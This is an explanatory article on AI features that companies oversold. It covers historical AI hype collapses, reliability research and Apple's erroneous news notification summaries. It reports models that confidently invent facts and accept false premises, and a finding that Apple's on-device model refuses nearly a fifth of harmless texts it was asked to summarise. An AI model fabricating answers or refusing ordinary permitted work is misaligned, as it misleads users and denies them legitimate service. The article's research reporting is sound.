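# Oversold AI features: the gap between what was announced and what products do, and the public reaction

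## What does it mean to say that an AI feature was oversold?

An AI feature is a function built on a generative AI model and placed inside a product that people already use, such as a phone, a search engine or a word processor. Since 2023, Apple, Google, Microsoft and many smaller companies have added such features to some of the world's most widely used products, and the features have often done less than the companies announced. A feature is oversold when it does less for the people who use it than the company told buyers or users it would. The strength of the underlying model matters only indirectly, because a company can oversell a feature or describe it honestly whether the model is excellent or mediocre.

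Most of these features rest on a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word. It writes by choosing a plausible word, adding it to the text and predicting again. The historian Thomas Haigh pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025) that ChatGPT, when released in November 2022, did not search the web and held no database of facts. Its sentences were probably true where its training text contained a strong pattern, but it still wrote fluently where the pattern was weak, and some of those sentences were false. Researchers use the term hallucination for a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. The lawyer Steven Schwartz became famous for filing a legal brief full of well-formatted references to cases that did not exist. When the other side challenged them, he asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it made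 those up too. Many later products fetch documents first and have the model write its answer from them, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation.

Engineers turn a model into a feature by writing ordinary software around it. For example, when a user opens a long thread in a mail program that summarises them, the program gathers the messages, puts a fixed set of instructions in front of them, sends everything to the model and shows the reply at the top of the screen. The model may run on the company's servers, or it may be an on-device model, a much smaller one that runs on the user's phone or laptop. Either way, the user didn't write the instructions or choose the model, and may never have wanted a summary.

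Companies had several reasons to hurry after ChatGPT. It had won a huge audience very quickly, and adding a model to a product was fairly easy. As Haigh recounts, developers had spent the 2010s packaging neural networks into services and code libraries that programmers could use with only a vague idea of how they worked. Investors were also paying attention. In a passage of the same column that the forum post *Criticism of AI hypes* reproduces, Haigh recalled that Nvidia, which makes the processors most AI models run on, reached the highest market valuation of any company in June 2024, while companies in many industries began to talk up their own investments. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives a general account of this kind of pressure, in which hype makes people think they have less time, so they act before the opportunity vanishes. That fits the mood of those years,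 but it doesn't establish why any particular company shipped a particular feature when it did.

The label "artificial intelligence" probably mattered as well. Haigh argues that selling language models under that name leads customers to expect abilities the models lack, such as the factual accuracy of the thinking computers in science fiction.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a model can do at its best, or on average in a test. Reliability is how consistently a product does its task correctly across its users and their inputs.

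AI researchers ran into the difference between an impressive demonstration and a reliable program long before language models. In 1971 Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student, presented SHRDLU, a program that held typed conversations about a simulated table of coloured blocks. In one long dialogue it answered intricate questions about the blocks' relative sizes, resolved pronouns and explained its own earlier moves. Textbooks reprinted extracts for decades. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Winograd later described the dialogue as carefully scripted and said the program was never robust enough to work reliably, even when limited to the blocks. The published answers were correct, but a reader of the dialogue had no way to tell how often the program would fail on other people's questions.

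How reliable an AI feature needs to be depends on its use. One wrong suggestion in thirty matters little if the product suggests emoji, but an error rate that high is alarming if it reads out the dose on a medicine bottle. "Unreliable" here therefore means wrong too often for the job, and no single percentage can define it for every product.

### Undelivered, unreliable, unwanted

People who say that an AI feature let them down may mean quite different things, and each complaint needs its own evidence.

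An undelivered feature is one that a company announced or advertised but did not ship on time. For example, a carmaker might advertise in spring that, by autumn, its dashboard assistant will notice faults and book garage visits. Some buyers choose the car for that reason, but in autumn the assistant still only changes the radio station. The evidence is what the company promised, by when, and what each later update contained. Accuracy can't be measured because the feature has not shipped. A real case is the delayed version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

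An unreliable feature did ship, but it is wrong too often for its use. For example, a pharmacy app that condenses medicine leaflets to two lines might get 97 in 100 right but drop the word "not" from a warning about alcohol in the other three. To judge the feature, someone has to draw a fair sample of summaries, check each against its leaflet and weigh how much harm each mistake could do. Screenshots on social media can show that an error happened, but not how often errors happen, because people post the absurd summaries and ignore the correct ones. Apple's AI summaries of news alerts, some of which contained false headlines, are an example of an unreliable feature.

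An unwanted feature is one that people object to whether or not it works. Suppose a photo service switches on automatic captions for every customer's albums. The captions are excellent, but customers are angry because the company never asked them and because they do not want software examining pictures of their children. Their objection would show up in how many turn the captions off, how many cancel, and what reasons they give, but not in an accuracy test.

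An unwanted feature is not necessarily oversold, since the company may have described it accurately. It is included here because anger about it appears in the same news stories and polls as anger about errors and delays. People then confuse one complaint with another. A company may answer customers who resent an imposed feature by citing better accuracy figures, or a critic may treat a missed launch date as proof that no model can do the task. A product can draw all three complaints if it arrives late, makes mistakes and can't be turned off. Some cases also involve AI washing, the usual term for false or exaggerated claims that a product uses AI or about what its AI can do.

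### Why companies promise before they can deliver

The early promise is sometimes plain dishonesty, but sociologists who study technology have long argued that promising is also part of how people get new technology built. Their field, the sociology of expectations, examines how pictures of future technology shape what people do in the present. Harro van Lente published work on the subject in 1993 and later co-wrote *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006) with Borup, Brown and colleagues. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarizes the field's central idea that promising a technology brings in investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. Brown and Michael's *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) adds that this matters most before a technology reaches the market, when it still needs funding but nobody has yet shown that it is useful.

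*Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes this process as a series of "promises-requirements cycles", and refers readers to van Lente for a fuller treatment. Someone begins with a vague picture of a possible world, and other people take it seriously enough to ask what exactly the technology would have to do. The answers become a list of functions, which justifies a funded project with some protection from ordinary demands for results. The project then produces something, and a new, more specific promise starts the next round. The gap between promise and reality may shrink over many rounds, although Borup and Konrad note that it does not always.

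They also write that with consumer products, the gap between what the seller promises and what the buyer gets is usually small, both in time and in content. AI features are an exception, because companies advertised phones and office software with the kind of promises used to seek research funding. An investor who backs an unproven technology knows it may fail and shares in the gains if it succeeds. Someone who buys a phone for a feature that is "coming soon" pays full price now and gets no share of the gains. An essay in Technology's Stories notes that a promise commits whoever makes it to a future course of action. Customers have more reason than venture capitalists to hold a company to that commitment.

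The best-known account of what happens when expectations fail is the research firm Gartner's "hype cycle", a curve that climbs to a peak of inflated expectations, drops into a trough of disillusionment and then rises gently to a plateau of productive use. Gartner tells clients that its method shows how a technology "will evolve over time". The main criticism is that most technologies do not evolve that way. Spokes.wiki, an online reference work, reports critics' estimate that perhaps a fifth go through the whole sequence, and a 2024 finding by The Economist that six in ten of those that enter the trough never climb out. Both figures are rough. One critic, David Gerard, objects that the model rests on no empirical studies and leaves out technologies that do not fit. He also says it comforts people with a failed product, who can always say that they are in the trough and that success comes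 next.

Borup and Konrad make a more limited claim in their account of "hype-disappointment cycles". Expectations build up, then sometimes collapse suddenly and no longer coordinate people. They may grow back, in the same form or a changed one, and collapse again. Borup and Konrad don't claim that a plateau must follow. Expectations for AI have collapsed this way several times.

### Three earlier collapses of confidence

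In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating a small set of Russian sentences into English. A decade of American government funding for machine translation followed. In 1964 the sponsoring agencies set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess progress, and its report came out in November 1966. *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) examines the report in detail. The committee printed recent output from four translation systems next to sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and the older sentences read better. The committee called early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging". Machine translation was also slower in practice. The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division took 109 days to translate documents with its own machine system, mostly because people had to correct the output and prepare it for publication,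 while outside contractors took at least 65.

The report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Hutchins thinks the committee was right about the quality of the translations but unfair in its method, because it compared general-purpose systems, two of them still prototypes, with a demonstration built to handle a few chosen sentences. He also warns against exaggerating the report's effect. Some university projects continued into the 1970s, and the Georgetown project that the committee criticised had received no funding since 1963.

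The British case is less clear. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. His assessment was published with specialists' replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill found "a pronounced feeling of disappointment" among researchers themselves, and noted that published predictions had gone further than most of them believed. He singled out one technical cause, the combinatorial explosion. As a program has more items to consider, the number of ways to arrange them grows far faster than any computer can search. Ten objects have about 3.6 million possible orders, and twenty have more than two billion billion. Methods that looked clever on a table of blocks therefore failed on anything larger, unless programmers supplied extensive detailed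 knowledge about the particular problem. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) notes that Lighthill still credited work on factory automation with tangible gains and directed his scorn at "pure" AI research.

According to an overview in the online edition of the report, Lighthill's verdict made British academics and funders lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows from archival papers that the council steered the inquiry from the start, and Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), says its purpose was to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory in Edinburgh. Haigh also doubts the familiar story that Lighthill set off an international collapse. In the United States, a 1973 law barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military use, which could by itself explain why some famous laboratories felt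 poorer. Meanwhile, the main American association for AI specialists grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978.

The collapse at the end of the 1980s was much broader, and it is the closest of the three to the present subject because this time companies had bought a product. That product was the expert system, a program that applied rules taken from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialists, drafted rules, tried them on test cases and went back to ask about the mistakes. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into manufacturing specifications. It started with 480 rules. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Startups multiplied and governments spent heavily. At a conference in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott warned of a coming "AI Winter"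 in which every startup would fail and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects.

Much of that came true. Haigh's explanation for the commercial part is that the showpiece worked, but customers could not afford the upkeep. Businesses that had bought software to replace scarce experts found that they had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC itself had 59 technical staff doing so, which few other companies could match. The Pentagon's research agency, disappointed in most of the AI projects it had funded since 1983, dropped its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its money towards high-performance computing. Haigh contrasts all this with relational databases, which went on sale at about the same time, also after bold claims and impressive prototypes. Insiders would have had trouble telling which of the two booms would last, but relational databases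 became standard equipment in business.

In each of these episodes, government agencies, a research council or corporate customers had paid for the work. The wider public heard about some of it, but only second-hand, since hardly anyone had a translation program or an expert system at home. Hutchins says ALPAC convinced ordinary people as well as scientists that machine translation was a failure, and the BBC broadcast a debate on Lighthill's conclusions. The AI features of the 2020s are on the phones of people who never looked for them and can see the mistakes themselves. These people can't cut a research budget, but they can switch a feature off, complain, cancel or vote. Such objections amount to a backlash when they become organised or widespread. The money now comes mainly from investors and the companies' own revenue, so a backlash can grow for a long time before it costs an AI laboratory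 anything.

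## Why can a capable model make an unreliable product?

Most AI features do tasks that are easy for current models, such as shortening an email or answering a factual question. But they can still make too many mistakes for their purpose, because the company has to get the same task right for millions of people, on messy text, and often with a much smaller model than the ones that set records in tests.

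### Chosen successes and average scores

A demonstration shows what a program did on an occasion that the presenter chose. Winograd had to script his SHRDLU dialogue, but a presenter with a language model can try again. Most products choose each word partly at random, so the same request can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Suppose an assistant books the right restaurant table on 60% of tries, and each try is independent. If a presenter records five tries, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds but only an 8% chance that all five do.

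Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) computes both from the same repeated runs and treats pass^k as a measure of consistency. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), the gap between a model's single-attempt score and its pass@k reflects solutions that the model can produce but does not produce consistently. A demonstration shows something like pass@k, so it can overstate how reliable a product will be in daily use, which is closer to pass^k.

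Counting the tasks a model solves at least once can rank models in the opposite order from counting the tasks it solves every time. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, gave three models eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. A Grok model solved 20 tasks at least once but only one on all eight attempts. Anthropic's Opus solved 17 at least once and six every time, while a Gemini model solved 19 at least once and none every time. Twenty-five tasks give only rough estimates, but a bank that looked only at the best attempts would have chosen Grok over Opus, which was more reliable.

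A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with known answers, is fairer than a demonstration because nobody picks out the successes afterwards. But it usually produces a single average, and its tasks are tidier than real ones. METR, a research nonprofit, tests AI agents, which are models that work through many steps using tools such as a web browser. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work, since each is self-contained and a computer can score the result. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

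### One error a day

A model that is usually right can still make frequent errors when a product uses it many times a day. If a phone summarises 50 alerts a day with 98% accuracy (both figures are invented), its user will see one wrong summary a day on average, and ten million such users will see ten million. The chance of a day without any error is 0.98^50, or about 36%, and the chance of an error-free week is below one in a thousand. To give this user an error-free day 95% of the time, the company would need about 99.9% accuracy, which means removing roughly 19 of every 20 errors.

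The 36% figure assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong summary doesn't change the chance that the next will be wrong. The average of one error a day doesn't depend on this assumption. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns against multiplying the reliabilities of a system's parts without evidence that they fail independently, and the same caution applies here.

Suppose instead that errors come in bunches. The 50 alerts arrive as ten conversations of five messages each, and a confusing conversation spoils all five summaries. If 2% of conversations are confusing, the user still sees one error a day on average. The chance of a clean day rises to 0.98^10, or about 82%, but each bad day brings at least five errors. Errors can also cluster by person. If a fifth of users have noisy group chats and an error rate of 10%, while everyone else has no errors, the overall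 accuracy is still 98%. Four users in five could rightly call the feature flawless, while the fifth would see an average of five mistakes a day.

Errors do cluster in practice, at least among agents. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on many instances of each type of business software task. One agent running Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 78.7% of the time and completed all ten instances for 40.6% of the task types. If every instance had the same independent chance of success, it would have completed all ten for only about 9% of types. Its failures were concentrated in particular kinds of work. A company willing to look for such failures can switch a feature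 off for the inputs that cause them.

A small trial can overstate or understate an agent's reliability. For an agent that succeeded in eight of ten trials, *AgentWorld* (2026) puts the chance of eight successes in a row at 2.2%, because only one in 45 of the possible sets of eight from those ten trials contains no failure. If the agent's true success rate were 80% and its attempts were independent, the chance would be about 17%. Ten trials are too few to show which figure is closer to the truth, but both are too low to reassure someone running a customer service desk.

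### Short, ambiguous and mistaken requests

Test questions usually contain everything needed to answer them, whereas people tend to leave out details and add them later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this hurts models' performance. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, cut each into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asked only when a boy would be ready for a snowball fight, then revealed in later messages how fast he made snowballs, how many he needed and how quickly they melted.

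Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39% when instructions were split across several messages. When the researchers put the same pieces in one message, the models regained about 95% of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the drop. The researchers also ran every conversation ten times to measure variation. Scores near the top of each set of ten fell by 16%, but the gap between near-best and near-worst more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but they guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then stuck with it.

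The problem persisted in later models. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The models averaged 92% when the user stated the task all at once and 55% when the same information came over several messages. If the user suggested a change and then withdrew it, the average dropped to 47%, although the task itself had not changed. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% on programming, but from 94% to 43% on database queries. Chen and colleagues suspect that recent work on coding assistants explains the small drop in programming.

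If so, the weakness reflects where companies have put their effort, and more training could remove much of it elsewhere. *Found in Conversation* (2026) supports this view. It trained models to give the same answers in a long conversation that they already gave to complete requests, and concluded that training can largely close the gap between the two. All of these experiments used simulated users. Laban and colleagues point out that theirs always supplied every necessary detail eventually, which real people often don't, so the loss in practice is probably larger.

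Products that fetch documents before answering have a similar problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that, in systems that use retrieval, spreading a question over several messages made poor answers worse but left the best ones largely intact. An average over repeated runs would hide most of this pattern.

Some requests also contain a mistake. "In what year did Sweden adopt the euro?" has no correct answer, because Sweden still uses the krona. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses a dataset of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions rested on a false premise, and models answered those as fluently as the others.

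Reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers, helps only a little. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning on queries based on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Some queries were neutral, and others were written as though the claim were settled. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2 to 11%, but the models still failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims. Models with reasoning also gave fewer noncommittal replies, so their wrong answers sounded firmer.

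### Why models guess

Models say "I don't know" less often than they should. Researchers call such an answer abstention. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. All three gave made-up answers: "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", an investment fund, and "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

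Kalai and colleagues' explanation has two parts. While a model learns to predict text, it can pick up spelling or the names of capital cities from recurring patterns. A stranger's birthday may appear only once, and no pattern predicts it. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that after this stage of training, the rate at which a model invents answers will be at least about the share of facts that appeared only once, even if the training text contains no errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

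Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual scoring rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. If a wrong answer instead lost L points, a model with probability p of being right would score p − L(1 − p) points on average by answering. That is better than the zero for "I don't know" only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

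The scoring method can change which model ranks higher. On a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also told four leading models of late 2025 that declining a question would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. If a right answer earns one point, this creates the same incentive as a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong one. All four models scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

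A product can reliably withhold answers that are likely to be wrong only if its model is well calibrated, meaning that the model's confidence matches its success rate. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right.

### Small models on ordinary phones

The strongest available model is often a poor fit for a feature that runs dozens of times a day on every customer's phone. Each request to a server costs the company money, makes the user wait for the network, and sends private text off the device. Apple (2025) described two models, a larger one for its servers and an on-device model with about 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. To make the smaller model fit, Apple trained it to work with only two bits per parameter, so its parameters take up about 0.75 gigabytes instead of the 6 gigabytes they would need at the more usual 16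 bits. Other phone makers face similar limits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the 2026 flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola run models of up to about 4 billion parameters.

A drawback of small models is their sensitivity to wording. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, the smallest models' performance fell more than the others' when harmless rewording was the only change. But size doesn't decide everything, and training matters a great deal at any size. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed them to reply that a species was unknown. Error rates ran from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano, a small model, to 92% for Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

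### An audit of Apple's on-device model

In August 2026, the independent audit *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) examined the general-purpose model, also of about 3 billion parameters, that Apple lets outside developers build into their apps. It queried the model on an ordinary laptop and gave the same items to three open models of similar size.

Apple generates its own summaries with a specialised adapter, an added component trained for the task, which outsiders can't use or test. These results come from the model without that adapter, so they show what an app developer could ship, not how often Apple's notification summaries are wrong.

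The auditors wrote 110 questions that rested on false premises. They counted a failure when a model gave an answer with a self-reported confidence of at least 80 out of 100. They also collected 310 harmless texts to summarise, including emails and news items, and used another language model to judge whether the original text supported each summary.

| Model | False-premise questions answered confidently | Summaries grounded | Harmless summaries refused |
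|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on-device | 69% | 86% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26% | 81% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13% | 74% | 0% |
| Ministral 3B | 7% | 68% | 0% |

Of the four models, Apple's was the best at sticking to a text and the worst at detecting questions that made no sense. It refused almost none of 150 ordinary questions that had answers, but it refused 57 of the 310 harmless texts, and Apple's more permissive setting did not help. A general instruction to be more careful would not fix both problems, because it would make the model refuse more harmless texts.

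The ranking depends heavily on the test. Llama 3.2 3B did fairly well in this audit but came last of 57 in a test about invented microbes, perhaps partly because the auditors ignored fabrications that a model offered with low confidence. The other models ran on a hosted service, not on a laptop. No human checked the judgements about grounding, although a second AI judge agreed with 88% of them. The auditors didn't record which version of Apple's software they tested, and later updates may behave differently.

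Pandey and colleagues' most worrying result is that the visible features of a confident answer barely indicate whether it is right. They gathered 3,019 short answers that the Apple model had given with high confidence, of which 858 were right and 2,161 wrong. They then trained a classifier to tell right from wrong using only 15 features a reader could notice, such as length, hedging words and stated confidence. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.55. A perfect classifier would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

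The model's confidence did not help identify wrong answers, because it averaged almost 99 out of 100 whether the answer was right or wrong. A reader who knew the subject could still catch a mistake. The test did not cover summaries, which a user can check against the original, but a summary saves no time if the user has to open the original message to check it.

### Asking five times

The auditors also tested a fix that any developer could add without access to the model's internals. The app asks the model the same question five times and shows an answer only if the responses agree well enough; otherwise it abstains. The rationale is that a model tends to repeat a fact it has learned but changes an invented answer from one try to the next. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong answers when asked for the title of Adam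 Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

On 76 of the false-premise questions, sampling cut the share of confident inventions from 75% to 3%. But it also led the app to answer only 28% of 103 ordinary factual questions. Without sampling, the model got 44 of these right and 59 wrong. With sampling, the app got 24 right and five wrong and declined the other 74. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43% to 83%, with 54 fewer wrong answers and 20 fewer right ones.

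That trade is well worth making for medicine doses but not for pub trivia. The repair also requires generating five times as much text, which uses more battery power and may take longer, although a phone can run some of the samples at the same time. Pandey and colleagues suggest saving it for high-stakes questions. Summaries would need a different way of checking agreement, because two good summaries of the same email rarely use the same words.

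Larger models face a similar trade-off. Kalai and colleagues had the four leading models answer each factual question twice and abstain if the answers conflicted. For every model, errors fell, but so did accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were correct. A team that chooses its product by the usual accuracy score would reject this change, even though it makes the product more trustworthy.

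### Has reliability risen as fast as capability?

The most thorough attempt to answer this is a Princeton University paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one with 165 research tasks, many requiring web searches, and one with 26 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight booking. They ran every task five times. In further runs they reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random or changed the format of the data. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

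They then tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts on which the agent succeeds. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks therefore scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task has the same accuracy but scores 0.04.

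Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate in customer service and close to nothing on the research tasks. Calibration improved noticeably, and so did compliance with rules such as those on refunds, which the researchers scored separately. Consistency hardly changed, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when a request was reworded. On the research tasks, newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed overall, but no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, which a product needs in order to warn its users.

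Newer models show the same unevenness. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks. If GPT-6 Astra solved a task labelled "stop" once, it solved it on all three attempts. On tasks labelled "divert", 11 of 13 agents did not solve any task on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on only 11% of them. Retrying didn't help, because the same failures recurred.

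Rabanser and colleagues accept that inconsistency would disappear if models were always right, but reply that current models are far from that. Until then, it matters whether failures occur on the same recognisable tasks, where a company can guard against them, or occur unpredictably. Their evidence covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and the choice of metrics was partly a matter of judgement.

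METR's data suggest faster progress. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. METR also calculates an 80% horizon and says the two trends are very similar. If so, the tasks that models complete fairly dependably have been getting longer at about the same rate.

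The tasks that models complete reliably are still much shorter than those they complete half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which tabulates METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and about 70 minutes at 80%. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the figures are about 17 hours and three hours. For recent models in general, requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the horizon to somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of its length, with wide margins of error.

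The Princeton and METR results are compatible because they measure different things. METR's trend implies that as models improve, they do a job of fixed difficulty more dependably. Rabanser and colleagues show that, apart from gains in accuracy, agents have become only slightly steadier. A feature that keeps doing the same simple job should therefore get better with each new model. If the company instead uses the better model for something harder, such as answering emails rather than summarising them, many of the old failures are likely to return.

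Even an 80% success rate is far too low for a phone feature. The imaginary phone with 50 alerts a day needed 99.9%. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, but it expects the trend at that level to look similar.

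## How reliable are AI summaries of notifications and news?

Apple's notification summaries are the closest real product to the imaginary phone with 50 alerts a day. A small model writes them throughout the day, and people read them before they open anything. In December 2024 and January 2025, some of these summaries attributed false news to the BBC, and Apple withdrew the feature from news apps. The circulated screenshots don't show how often the summaries are wrong. Researchers have measured errors in two related tasks, answering questions about the news and condensing news articles, but their results seem at first to conflict.

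### How several alerts become one line

If three notifications from the same app are waiting on the lock screen, an iPhone combines them into one short digest at the top of the stack, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence Notification Summary on iOS and Mac*. It can also shorten a single long message. In *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that, as he understood it, Apple's own 3-billion-parameter on-device model writes the summaries. The model composes new text instead of truncating the original, so a digest can include a claim that was in none of the alerts.

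Headlines are hard to summarize because an editor has already compressed them. Nearly every remaining word matters, and shortening them again can easily remove the word that tells readers who did what, or whether it has happened yet. In late 2024, The New York Times sent an alert about the International Criminal Court's warrant for the arrest of Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister. Apple's summary dropped the word "warrant" and read "Netanyahu arrested", although he was still free.

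In the BBC's case, Apple's summary was "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Prosecutors had charged Mangione with murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson. The summary kept the suspect and the shooting but left out the victim, so Mangione became both the gunman and the person shot. This explanation is inferred from the wording alone, since outsiders can't see how the model produced the summary.

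AI summaries also misrepresent private messages. heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* mentions one that made a message about a tough hike look like a report of a suicide. One commenter on the Apple news site MacRumors left the feature on because its versions of a partner's messages were funny. People can usually guess what a strangely summarized text meant because they know the friend who sent it, but they have no such background knowledge when they read a headline about a murder suspect.

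Readers also had little reason to suspect that anyone other than the BBC had written the false headline. It appeared with the BBC's logo, and the only sign of Apple's involvement was a small icon of an arrow and two lines of text. Publishers can pay for such mistakes. In BBC research cited in the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters.)

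### The BBC's complaint and Apple's response

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in June 2024 and began releasing it on iPhones later that year. The summaries reached many more users in December with iOS 18.2, an iPhone software update. By 14 December the BBC had complained to Apple about the Mangione headline. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders then called on Apple to withdraw the feature. Vincent Berthier, who heads the group's technology desk, said that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice", as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries*.

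More false alerts followed. One said that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before the event. Another said that the Spanish tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The BBC told Apple that some summaries were entirely wrong, and Britain's National Union of Journalists joined the calls to remove the feature.

Apple first responded publicly in early January 2025. In a statement reprinted in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025), it said the features were still in beta testing and that it was improving them with users' feedback. It promised an update to make clearer when Apple Intelligence had written the text. Apple also told the BBC that receiving the summaries was optional.

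That defence was weak. The feature was optional, but Apple had switched it on by default, so users had to know it existed before they could turn it off. Only the phone's owner could do that, which did not help the publisher who had complained about a false headline under its name. The promised label would not have fixed the problem either, because readers could know who wrote a sentence and still not know whether it was true.

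Apple suspended the summaries about a week after saying it had no plans to do so, according to Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors*. The suspension first appeared on 16 January in a test version of iOS 18.3, and the finished update came out on 27 January. In release notes quoted by MacRumors (2025), Apple said that summaries for news and entertainment apps were "temporarily unavailable" and would return for users who had opted in.

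Summaries continued for all other apps, with three changes. Apple put them in italics to distinguish them from ordinary notifications. It added a warning in the settings that the feature was a beta and might make errors. It also let users switch summaries off for one app from the lock screen, by swiping left on a notification and opening its options, as 9to5Mac describes. None of these changes made the summaries more accurate. Only the suspension stopped false headlines, by removing accurate and inaccurate summaries alike.

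### News summaries return

Apple restored news summaries in iOS 26, released on 15 September 2025, after more than seven months without them. Anyone who turns them on now sees a red warning that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines", and each news digest includes a note that Apple Intelligence wrote it.

Reports differ on whether the test version turns on news summaries by default. Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*, wrote that the phone prompts users to accept or refuse summaries for three groups of apps: news and entertainment, communication and social, and everything else. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* reported that news summaries switch on automatically. If iDownloadBlog is right, far more people would receive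 summaries they never chose.

Apple said little about how it had changed the model. After a month of use, a writer at 9to5Mac thought the news summaries were better than before, while TechRadar's *I’ve disabled this iOS 26 Apple Intelligence feature* reported progress but still considered notification summaries unready. Each account is one person's impression of the feature on their own phone. If errors are as rare as one in 50, a month of casual reading can't show whether the feature is fixed or only slightly better, especially as few people check a summary that looks plausible.

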